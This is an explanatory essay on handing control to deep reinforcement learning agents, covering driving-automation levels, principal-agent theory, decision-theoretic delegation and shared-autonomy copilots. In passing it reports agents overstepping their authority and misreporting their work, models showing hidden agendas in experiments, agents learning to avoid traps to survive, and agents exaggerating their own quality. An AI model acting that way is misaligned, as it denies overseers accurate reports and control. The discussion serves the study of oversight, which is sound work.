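# Handing Control to a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent: How People and Learned Controllers Share Authority, and How the Agent's Objectives Should Be Set

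## What it means to hand control to a trained agent

Deep reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action and receives a numerical score. Training gradually adjusts the agent's neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, so that later actions score higher. The method first became well known for playing board games and video games. By 2021 it also had practical uses. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) mentions cooling Google's data centres, choosing notifications on Facebook and parts of electronic trading at J.P. Morgan. Developers also use reinforcement learning, together with other methods, to train the language-model agents that write software and operate computers on request.

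People hand control to trained agents in different ways. A pilot may keep hold of the stick while an agent corrects the pilot's commands. A driver may let the car control its speed but continue to steer. A programmer may type one sentence and leave the agent to write the code unsupervised, with good or bad results. In most of these cases, a designer chose the agent's objective before the user became involved, and the user neither trains the agent nor studies how it works. Anyone judging such an arrangement therefore has to ask how much authority the user has given up and whether the agent's objective suits that user.

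### A car whose speed an agent sets

Take a car on an empty motorway. The driver steers and has chosen a cruising speed of 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. An agent works the accelerator and the brake. Once a second it reads the car's speed and picks an acceleration of 0, 1 or 2 metres per second squared, or the same amounts of braking. (A real controller decides many times a second and also tracks the vehicle in front.)

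The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from the reading. Part of a policy might be "at 28, accelerate by 1; at 30, hold." A driver who controls the speed by foot has a policy too, though nobody has written it down. With one reading and five possible actions, a small table could hold the whole policy, and early reinforcement learning used such tables. As Whittlestone and colleagues explain, most interesting problems have far too many possible situations for a table, so deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network. The network produces an action in every situation, but the action may be a poor one in situations that never came up in training.

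The scores come from a reward function, a formula that the designer writes. For this car it might be:

reward = −|speed − 30| − acceleration²

with the speed taken at the end of each second. The first term costs the agent points for being away from the chosen speed, and the other costs it points for changes that passengers would feel. The formula grades what the agent does without telling it what it should have done.

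The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Suppose the car is doing 28. If the agent holds that speed for ten seconds, it loses 2 points a second and ends with a return of −20. If it speeds up by 1 each second for two seconds and then holds, its rewards are −2, then −1, then 0 every second after that, for a return of −3.

To act well, the agent needs to know the value of each possible action. This action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. At 28 metres per second, the action values are as follows.

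| Acceleration now | Reward this second | Best return after that | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Holding the speed and accelerating gently earn the same reward this second, but accelerating gently has the higher action value because it leaves the car in a better position for the next second. In symbols, the action value is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′), where s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In real traffic s′ is uncertain, so the agent averages over the possible outcomes, and many designs also count distant rewards for slightly less than near ones. The agent begins with arbitrary guesses of the action values, drives badly, usually in simulation, and corrects the guesses after each attempt. In some agents the network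 outputs action values and a simple rule picks the action with the highest value, while in others the network outputs the action directly.

The driver chose only the target speed of 30, and the designer chose the rest of the objective. The designer decided to square the acceleration, to treat a speed of 32 as no worse than 28, and to leave out fuel. A driver who would happily take half a minute to reach cruising speed to save petrol has no way to set that preference.

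### The powers that can change hands

Control over the car consists of several powers, and this driver has given up only some of them. Someone sets the goal, and someone chooses each action. Someone may also hold a veto, which blocks an action without replacing it, as when a car proposes to change lanes and the driver declines. Someone can take over and act in the agent's place, perhaps for only three seconds, after which the agent carries on as before. Someone can also end the arrangement by switching the feature off for good.

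A person can hold some of these powers without the others. The best-known account of how they divide on the road is the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Even at Level 5, SAE International (2021) does not count choosing where and when to travel as part of the driving task, so that part of the goal never passes to the system.

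The user's power to take back control weakens as the level of automation rises. At Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the user can only request control, and the system may delay releasing it until somebody is driving or the car has come to a reasonably safe stop. The delay is sensible because a passenger who wakes up and hits the button at 108 km/h may not be ready to drive.

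### From advice to full delegation

Once the powers are separated, the common ways of sharing control can be roughly ordered by how much moment-to-moment choice the agent has.

| Setting | In the car | Who chooses each action | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The dashboard shows a suggested speed | The driver | Decide whether to follow it |
| Blended commands | The pedal and the agent's preferred acceleration together determine what the car does | Both, through a combining rule | Keep giving commands |
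| Alternating control | The agent holds the speed on the motorway and the driver resumes at the exit | Whoever has the turn | Be ready when the turn changes |
| Supervised operation | The agent sets the speed while the driver watches the road | The agent, unless the driver overrides it | Watch all the time |
| Full delegation | A passenger names a destination | The agent | Nothing until the result |

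The order of the rows is a poor guide to danger, or even to how much influence the person keeps. A blended controller that gives the driver's pedal very little weight may leave the driver with less say than a supervised one that the driver can switch off by tapping the brake. Blending also makes the driver's veto less clear. If the driver brakes while the agent's preferred action is to accelerate, the result is somewhere in between, unless the combining rule gives the brake priority. Real products can also fit more than one row. A cruise control that the driver must watch and can interrupt is both supervised and alternating.

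Full delegation is now most common on computers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request such as "fix a piece of code" leaves open how to do the work, so the user gives the agent discretion over the method as well as the authority to carry it out. The table does not show this discretion. The paper cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a whole task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025.

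Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 posts with at least one such failure and sorted the failures into 23 categories, including agents that overstepped their authority and agents that misreported what they had done. We can't estimate from these posts how common the failures are, because people tend to post about what annoyed them and the software that sorted the posts was set to avoid false alarms even if that meant missing real cases. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Their ratings may not match what people actually notice, but if they are even roughly right, a user who has full power to veto the agent's actions and take over may fail to use it when the failure is most severe.

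### Levels of automation

Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for people operating undersea vehicles remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) considered which functions to automate as well as how far. Their model separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level of automation. In the car, an advice display gathers and analyses information and suggests a decision, but the driver makes the final choice and works the pedal. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A scale can obscure this by making it seem that the machine takes over parts of a fixed job. Critics of single scales add that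 they make it look as if more automation must always mean less human control.

The SAE levels form a single scale based on what the person still has to do. An agent that controls only the speed, adjusting it to the traffic, is Level 1. The driver steers, watches the road and brakes if the car fails to keep its distance, for example in a curve. At Level 2 the system also steers, but the driver must still supervise it. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising but must respond when the system signals for help. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to respond, but Level 4, unlike Level 5, works only under set conditions, such as within one city. Cruise control that holds a set speed regardless of traffic does not count as driving automation, and neither does automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly.

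These levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver, though a neglectful one. Defining levels by assigned role is reasonable because a product's classification has to be the same for every copy, but it means that a level is not evidence that anyone is watching.

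*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents that work on computers, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may be unable to take over, and can only pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. In its summary, the agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission for a risky step, and an observer can only monitor.

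Feng and colleagues make the more useful claim that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a small, well-defined task. If that is right, an agent's capability does not by itself justify giving it more authority. Whether more authority is worthwhile also depends on factors such as how much effort it takes to watch the agent and how much harm a mistake would do.

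### How this differs from delegating to a person

Delegating work to someone with different aims is an old problem, which economists call the principal-agent problem. The person who delegates (the principal) relies on someone who may put their own interests first and withhold information. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. They think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that advanced language models have shown something like one in controlled experiments. A more common problem is that designers give the system an imperfect or incomplete objective, which it then achieves without doing what they intended. This is the concern to take seriously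 for a speed controller with a handful of inputs.

An employer can tell a chauffeur that a passenger gets carsick, and the chauffeur will drive differently that same afternoon, even though the chauffeur's motives also formed before the two met. The speed agent has no input for carsickness. The penalty on acceleration shaped the network during training, but the finished network typically runs without computing the reward function. Changing the reward formula therefore doesn't affect how the car drives until someone retrains the network.

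Whittlestone and colleagues expect reward functions to favour the people who design or profit from them, even where intentions are good. Their example is a social media company that rewards its system for engagement. Engagement can rise because people find more that they enjoy or because they see more that provokes them, and the company earns revenue either way.

Even if the designer writes exactly the right reward formula, the network may learn something else, and nobody can check simply by reading the policy off its numbers. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, by Tallinn and Ngo, describes an agent that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps that would disable it. An agent that avoids traps to finish its tasks earns almost the same reward as one that avoids them to survive, so training does little to favor one over the other. They would behave differently only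 if somebody told them to walk into a trap. Tallinn and Ngo suggest giving such instructions during training and rewarding the agent for obeying them, though this works only for the confusions that a designer thinks of.

An employer cannot read a chauffeur's mind but can ask what the chauffeur is thinking, and their shared background helps the employer understand the answer. Engineers can run a trained agent through the same emergency ten thousand times in simulation, which would be impractical with a chauffeur. However, these tests only show how the agent behaves in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

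Speed also makes an agent hard to oversee. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Human oversight usually means keeping a person "in the loop", able to intervene in every decision. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that this suits systems that support identifiable decisions by a doctor or a stockbroker, but not a system that constantly adjusts a building's energy use. Such a system may make too many decisions for anyone to review even afterwards, and may be too opaque for anyone to spot a mistake as it happens. If it goes on learning after its release, its behaviour may also change faster than the overseer can track.

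Designers can set limits in advance, such as a threshold at which the system shuts down and alerts a person. Whittlestone and colleagues leave open whether this is enough oversight, or whether people should hold back from using such systems until something better exists. The driver of the car is better placed to oversee a controller than the building's manager. Nobody can review 36,000 small changes of acceleration, but they add up to a speed and a distance that the driver can see through the windscreen and correct by braking. Oversight of a fast controller seems most workable where its decisions add up to something a person can perceive in time to act.

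### Tools, delegates and autonomous systems

Tallinn and Ngo distinguish three ways of building future AI systems, which differ in how much the system does on its own initiative. The systems they discuss are far more general than a speed controller. A tool performs specific tasks through a purpose-built interface. A fully autonomous system acquires goals in training and pursues them for as long as it runs, perhaps without any person having control or a veto. A delegate falls between the two. It can make decisions and carry them out without step-by-step instructions, but it acts only on request and has no lasting goals outside the tasks that people give it.

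The speed agent has features of both a tool and a delegate. Its user controls it with buttons, like a tool, but it makes thousands of choices between presses, which seems more like what a delegate does. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and works on a computer for an hour is much closer to what Tallinn and Ngo have in mind.

Tallinn and Ngo define an aligned delegate as one that tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of the tasks it has received. That scope depends on what the principal said, as a sensible listener would understand it, including what was implied. They mean "only" strictly, and even suggest penalising an agent in training for doing something useful outside its task. This is partly because a user can judge whether an action was within the request far more easily than whether its long-term consequences will be good.

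They add a principle of deference, which is that we should be wary of designing AI systems that act when their principals have explicitly told them not to. They are arguing against the more ambitious idea that an AI should serve a person's ideal preferences or true interests. A system built on that idea might calculate that it understands those interests better than the person does, and then withhold information or disobey. The principle only covers acting when told not to, so an aligned delegate may still refuse an instruction to do something illegal or unethical.

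Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge that deference has drawbacks. The delegate will pass up actions that would help its user if nobody asked for them, and it will not actively stop the user from making a series of bad choices. If a driver sets the car's speed to 30 metres per second in thick fog, the agent complies. Tallinn and Ngo regard this deference as a feature, because a clear boundary guards against a gradual slide into full autonomy before anyone understands the risks. Other parties can limit beforehand what the user may ask for. Tallinn and Ngo note that developers will want the agent to obey users only within their terms and conditions, and governments will want it to obey users only within the law, so a manufacturer could cap the speed in poor visibility without breaking the principle.

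Refusing is harder to separate from acting in a moving car than in a conversation. If the driver presses the accelerator while heading towards a stationary lorry, the agent can decline to speed up, which is a refusal and which the principle allows. Braking would be acting against the driver's instruction, or close to it. But if the agent does nothing at 30 metres per second, the car will be 30 metres closer to the lorry a second later, and the people in the lorry never agreed to defer to the driver.

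## When handing over control is worth it

Delegating to someone with different aims can still be worthwhile. An investor would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but does so because the adviser knows more. The user of a trained agent makes a similar choice, usually with less information. The user must decide before knowing which situations will come up, and with only a rough idea of the agent's objectives and ability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a problem in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing when outcomes are uncertain.

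### Values, accuracy and reach

In one model of handing over control, the user and the agent can differ in values (how good they consider each outcome), accuracy (how well their beliefs match the world) and reach (the range of problems they can act on). Greater reach can help or hurt the user. For example, a car with radar can drive its owner to work in fog that would otherwise have kept them at home, but this exposes them to the risks of driving in fog.

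To choose whether to hand over control, the user compares the average payoff from deciding alone, across the problems the user would meet, with the average payoff from letting the agent decide, across the problems the agent would meet. Both averages use the user's own values, since the user is choosing.

Unlike these plain averages, the paper's scoring rule also penalizes missed gains, which can reverse the answer. In one example, Alice can pay a cautious adviser $50 to decide whether to open a box that may hold a large loss. The paper concludes that she should hire the adviser, but the twelve equally likely outcomes in its table average a loss of about $2, even though the table leaves out the fee whenever the box stays shut. Alice would lose nothing if she skipped the adviser and left the box shut, so plain averages are the safer guide.

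### Trusting an agent with every decision

Universal delegation means being willing to hand the agent any problem. An earlier theorem by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues shows that, when the agent shares the user's values, users are willing to do this if and only if they "totally trust" the agent. Total trust means that a user who learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t will also expect it to be at least t, so E_user[X | E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every threshold t. For example, a driver who learns that the agent expects at least 40 metres of clear road must also expect at least 40, and the same must hold for tomorrow's temperature and the price of petrol.

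Herrmann and colleagues prove that if values may differ as well, universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment. A user who learned exactly what the agent believes and wants would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of actions. They prove this by constructing a problem in which any disagreement harms the user. If the fully informed user would brake where the agent would change lanes, there is a possible problem with only those two options, where the choice matters only in the circumstances in which the user and agent disagree. Delegating that problem makes the user worse off, so universal delegation fails.

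The result depends on the range of problems including such a case. Over a narrower range, a disagreement may never leave the user worse off. Suppose a forecasting agent puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it always rains and at 40% on days when it never does, while the user alone would always guess 50%. The agent is far too cautious, and would refuse to risk 90 cents to win 10 on a day when rain is certain. Even so, the user does at least as well letting it handle every bet on whether it will rain as they would betting alone.

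### One agent, two tasks

Differences in values can be tolerable for the same reason. Suppose an agent controls the gap to the vehicle ahead, and its designer set the target 3 metres shorter than the driver likes. The agent has good radar and misses its target by only 1 metre, too long as often as too short. The driver aims for the right gap but judges distance by eye, missing by 8 metres on the motorway and 1 metre in a slow queue, also too long as often as too short. The penalty for each gap is the square of its difference from the gap the driver wants, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty.

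| Task | Gap the driver wants | Gaps the driver leaves | Driver's average penalty | Gaps the agent leaves | Agent's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 60 m | 52 or 68 m | 64 | 56 or 58 m | 10 |
| Slow queue | 5 m | 4 or 6 m | 1 | 1 or 3 m | 10 |

The driver should hand over the motorway and keep the queue. The agent is equally accurate and equally misaligned in both, but the driver needs much less help in the queue. With this penalty, delegation pays when

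(difference in aims)² + (agent's error)² < (user's error)²

which is 9 + 1 against 64 on the motorway and against 1 in the queue.

The driver doesn't need to know the agent's target exactly. If there were a 10% chance that the agent aimed 12 metres short instead of 3, its average penalty would rise to 23.5, still well below 64. If judging gaps in a queue is tiring enough to add more than 9 points to the driver's penalty, handing over control there also makes sense. Handing over saves less effort if the driver must still watch the road, as at SAE Levels 1 and 2.

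Economists had already found a similar rule for organisations. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

### What the proofs assume about the user

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the user and the agent both hold consistent probabilities, update them correctly on new evidence and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Their theorem on differing values also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. They accept that these assumptions rarely hold, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent. They defend the model as a benchmark, arguing that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a transparent,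 rational agent, it is harder to justify with an opaque one.

This is a good defence of the result on universal delegation. It is a weaker defence of limited delegation, which is worthwhile only if the user can roughly estimate both the agent's bias and their own error. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were much more likely to hand decisions to it. So people seem to act on their beliefs about the agent, but those beliefs may be wrong.

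*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested what people believe an AI would choose. In the study, 300 people in the United States made nine choices with real money at stake, such as how much to bet or to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would choose for a user in those problems and one more, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to share their own tastes, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. The experiment measured predictions rather than delegation, and newer models may choose more as people expect. Projecting one's own tastes onto the model seems likelier to remain a source of error, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the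 same model.

The researchers also show, in a mathematical model, that a better-aligned agent can leave a user who underestimates its bias worse off. For example, a driver might miss by 2 metres, for an average penalty of 4, and believe the agent's bias is half its true size. If the true bias is 4 metres, the driver expects a penalty of 5 from the agent and keeps the task. If the manufacturer then cuts the bias to 3 metres, the driver expects a penalty of 3.25 and hands over the task, but the real penalty is 10, compared with 4 for keeping it.

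Users could learn from experience when to hand over control if the task recurs and errors do little harm. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the user tries both handing over control and keeping it, and tracks the results. Software can also make the choice, as learned managers do when they switch control between a person and an agent. Trial and error is a poor method when one mistake could kill somebody.

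### How much discretion to give

A user or designer who delegates must also decide how freely the agent may act. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic account of the principal-agent problem divides the cost of delegating into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently from the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI agents. Giving an agent wider authority reduces monitoring, because the user reviews less, but increases the remaining loss, because more actions can go wrong.

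A useful delegate therefore needs more than matching goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that it also needs enough discretion to use its better knowledge or greater abilities, which they say economists' standard theory seldom stresses. A speed agent that had to ask the driver before every change of acceleration would get little use out of its radar. But the same discretion makes an agent harmful if its goals are misaligned.

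Korinek and Balwit also note that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, such as a bonus, to steer the agent, whereas the designer of an AI system can try to build in the right goals. To do so, the designer has to work out what the principal wants, convey it to the system and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and any of these steps can fail.

Deciding how much discretion to give an agent is hardest when the person delegating cannot say which circumstances are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal whose ideal action could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and an agent that knows the ideal but always prefers an action higher by a fixed amount b. If the principal must fix the permitted actions in advance and wants to limit the worst case, it is best to give the agent full freedom when b is at most 1/2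 and none when b is larger. Partial restrictions don't improve the worst case, because as long as the agent's choice depends on what it knows, there is some situation in which it takes its own preferred action, which is b above the principal's ideal.

The principal can do better by partly randomising what the agent may do. With b at 1/2, this cuts the worst expected penalty from 1/4 to 3/16. The best such rule always allows one default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a range higher up. The forbidden range stops the agent from choosing a slightly higher action when there is little reason to leave the default. Few drivers would accept a controller whose permissions were set at random, but it is easier to imagine a car with a default action and a high bar for moving far from it.

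Restricting the cases an agent can affect also limits the damage it can do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that recommends patients for treatment and may be either helpful or hostile. Suppose 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only one piece of information, which separates 1% of patients from the rest. Even a hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. If the information separated out a larger share, a helpful AI could do more good, but a hostile one could do more harm. A manufacturer applies the same logic when it allows a new driving agent on only one stretch of motorway.

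Users may feel safest if they keep a veto, but Dessein found that a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. His result concerns agents that know more than the principal and can choose their proposals strategically. A speed controller that doesn't anticipate the driver's braking has no such strategy, so the finding is no reason to remove the brake pedal. (The off-switch game asks the reverse question, whether an agent unsure of its user's wishes would let the user switch it off.)

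### When several people's agents meet

So far the user's payoff has depended on one agent, but on a road it also depends on other people's agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several people who each hand all their decisions to their own agent. It separates problems of control, between a person and their agent, from problems of cooperation among the agents.

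Both kinds of problem can come from poor alignment or poor capability. A car that takes the wrong route may rank the routes differently from its passenger, or it may rank them the same way but miscalculate. Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by comparing how the two parties rank all possible outcomes. They measure an agent's capability by how much it gets of the payoff available to it, given what the others do. They prove that any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability, so making an agent more capable doesn't by itself make it better aligned.

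In their example, two cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each car. If both choose the beachfront, congestion reduces its value to 0. Suppose each passenger has exactly the same preferences as their car. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had split up, one passenger would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. Neither car disobeyed its passenger or made a mistake. Aligning each car more closely with its passenger would change nothing, but an agreement to take turns on the motorway would help.

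Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games this kind of shortfall can be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, even when every agent serves its own principal perfectly. Small errors by individual agents can also compound, although the losses are smaller in many games. In their experiments on small, randomly generated games, the principals did better as alignment and capability improved. They did not test vehicles, and their model leaves out people who still drive themselves, so it does not describe today's roads.

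The value of handing control to a car can change for one buyer when the neighbours buy the same car. Delegating may also harm other people in ways that neither the user nor the agent takes into account. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is alignment with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. For example, a short following distance may suit a car's owner but frighten the driver in front. Aligning the car better with its owner wouldn't fix that. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment will generally need outside intervention, such as laws and social norms.

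### Who answers for the result

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority. An agent with little record of reliability gets spending caps and mandatory oversight, while a trusted one works with fewer checks. An agent that delegates part of its task should grant only the permissions needed for that part. Delegators should also divide work into pieces small enough to verify, and be stricter about irreversible actions.

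Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent accountable to whoever engaged it, including for work it passed on. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent can't pay damages itself, so they suggest a deposit that it forfeits if it fails.

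The framework also warns against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no meaningful control but takes the blame. This can happen even when the person gives final approval. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI that selects and frames the options can gain real authority while a person still approves every decision. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to demand more thought from the person when uncertainty is high, but they recognise that too many requests lead people to approve without checking.

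These proposals are reasonable, but the paper offers no experiment or data of its own to support them. It argues from research on organisations, automation and computer security. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) mistakenly describes it as a "comprehensive empirical study".

Some evidence supports the narrower idea that delegators should rely on verified records. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, some of which exaggerated their own quality. Choosing agents by their own claims gave an average result of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random, while choosing by verified quality came close to the best possible result. In a check with real Claude models, choosing by self-claimed quality also did worse than choosing at random (8.90 against 9.30). The study included dishonest agents by design, so it shows their effect but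 not how common they are. It also did not test whether liability firebreaks or graduated authority would improve safety.

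## How the person's commands and the agent's are combined

When a person and an agent share control of a machine, their commands will sometimes differ. A drone pilot might push the stick to the left while the agent's preferred action is to hover. A combining rule has to turn the two commands into a single action, many times a second. Designers usually fix this rule in advance. It can matter as much as the reward function, because it determines when there is good enough reason to override the person. Researchers call this way of sharing control "shared autonomy", and often refer to the person as the pilot and the agent as the copilot.

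### Overriding only costly commands

A copilot often lacks information that the pilot has. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a small spacecraft between two flags that appear in a new place each time. The player can see the flags, but the copilot receives only the craft's position, speed and tilt, and whether its legs are touching the ground. The copilot can learn to keep the craft level, but it can infer where to land only from the player's commands.

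Earlier copilots relied on some combination of a list of possible goals, a model of the physics and a model of how people act when pursuing each goal. Reddy and colleagues wanted a copilot that needed none of these. Their network takes the player's current command as input along with the sensor readings, and outputs an action value for each of the game's six actions. If players tend to press left when the flags are on the left, the network can learn that connection during training without anyone describing it.

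A copilot that always took the action with the highest value would ignore the player's choices. It would also make those choices worse, because people steer by watching what their commands do. The copilot therefore chooses each action in three steps:

1. Subtract the lowest action value from all of them, so that the worst action scores 0.
2. Keep every action whose score is at least (1 − α) times the best score.
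3. Carry out whichever of these actions is closest to the player's command.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. At α = 0 the copilot always takes its own best action, and at α = 1 it always follows the player's command. Suppose the best action scores 10 and the player's command scores 5. With α = 0.6 an action needs a score of at least 4, so the copilot follows the command. With α = 0.3 an action needs at least 7, so the copilot replaces the command with the nearest action that qualifies. The subtraction is needed because action values are often negative. Without it, a best value of −3 would give a threshold of −1.2 at α = 0.6, and even the best action would not meet it.

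The same rule could govern the speed agent from the motorway example. The car is doing 28 metres per second and the target is 30.

| Driver's command | Action value | Score after subtraction | Carried out at α = 0.6 | Carried out at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake by 2 | −17 | 0 | Brake by 1 | Hold speed |
| Brake by 1 | −10 | 7 | Brake by 1 | Hold speed |
| Hold speed | −5 | 12 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
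| Accelerate by 1 | −3 | 14 | Accelerate by 1 | Accelerate by 1 |
| Accelerate by 2 | −4 | 13 | Accelerate by 2 | Accelerate by 2 |

Suppose the driver brakes hard because a lorry has stopped ahead. This agent's reward covers only speed and comfort, so hard braking has the lowest value and the rule weakens the driver's command at either setting. The rule protects a person least when they have noticed something that the agent's inputs and rewards leave out. A copilot that takes the command as an input could learn that hard braking signals danger, but only if such emergencies occurred in training.

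The rule also measures a mistake as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst actions, so it does not depend on the reward's units. But the loss that a fixed α allows grows with that gap, so it is largest where the choice of action matters most. If the worst action scores 1 point less than the best, then at α = 0.6 the copilot overrides any command that loses more than 0.6 points. If the worst action scores 1,000 points less, a command that loses 600 points still stands.

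### Simulated pilots, players and drones

The α rule is meant to complete the user's task while tolerating a set amount of error. For training, Reddy and colleagues split the reward into two parts. The designer writes the first part, general terms that should suit any user, which in Lunar Lander penalise speed and tilt. The second part is feedback that depends on what the user wanted, such as a large bonus for landing at the right site and a large penalty for crashing. The user can give this feedback with one button press at the end of each attempt. The split saves the user time because the copilot can learn general skills in simulation before it works with a user.

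The researchers first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The "laggy" and "noisy" pilots were good players, but the laggy one repeated its previous action 85% of the time and the noisy one acted at random 30% of the time. The "sensor" pilot fired the side thruster that indicated the direction of the landing site and did nothing to counter gravity.

| Pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
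|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

On its own, the copilot landed at the right site only 3% of the time. The laggy and noisy pilots did best with α at about 0.5. The sensor pilot did best with α at 0, because its commands helped show which way to go but worked very badly when carried out directly. So a designer can't choose the best α without knowing what kind of pilot will use the copilot.

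A separate test paired copilots with pilots they had not trained with. The sensor pilot landed in 46% of attempts with its own copilot, in 10% with the noisy pilot's copilot and never with the laggy pilot's. The laggy and noisy pilots could swap copilots without doing worse, and the laggy pilot did slightly better with the noisy pilot's copilot (38% against 31%). So a mismatch seems to matter much more when the pilots' commands mean different things than when the pilots only make different mistakes.

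Twelve people then played the game, with α set at 0.6. Reddy and colleagues made the craft's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard for people, and they adjusted the copilot to each player. All 12 landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. Players with the copilot also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often too. Players found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes, though somewhat inconsistent. They also thought it steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. The designer's general terms may explain this slowness, since they penalised speed whether or not the player minded it.

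Four people also flew a real drone. They had to land it on a pad within 30 seconds with its camera facing one of four objects, and only the pilot knew which object. All four did better with the copilot, but the researchers call this evidence mainly anecdotal. The test also gives little evidence about intermediate values of α, because the copilot used α = 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and α = 0 otherwise, so in effect the two took turns. Pilots typically turned the drone towards the object and then released the keys while the copilot flew to the pad, so each did the part it was good at and no command had to be a compromise.

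### Making the smallest correction

The α rule needs a short list of actions to compare, but a steering wheel can turn to any angle. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) instead trained a copilot that adds a correction, called a residual, to the pilot's command. If the pilot asks for 60% thrust and the correction is +15 percentage points, the engine delivers 75%.

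A copilot that could add any correction might prevent every crash by cancelling the pilot's commands and keeping the vehicle still. Schaff and Walter therefore made the size of the corrections the thing to minimise:

minimise the average size of the correction, subject to average return ≥ d

The return comes from a reward function that penalises crashing and flying out of bounds and encourages slow, level flight, but leaves out the pilot's destination. The designer chooses the minimum return, d. Training adds λ × (d − return) to the quantity that the copilot minimises, where the weight λ sets how much safe flying matters relative to small corrections. λ rises while the return is below d and falls once the return exceeds d.

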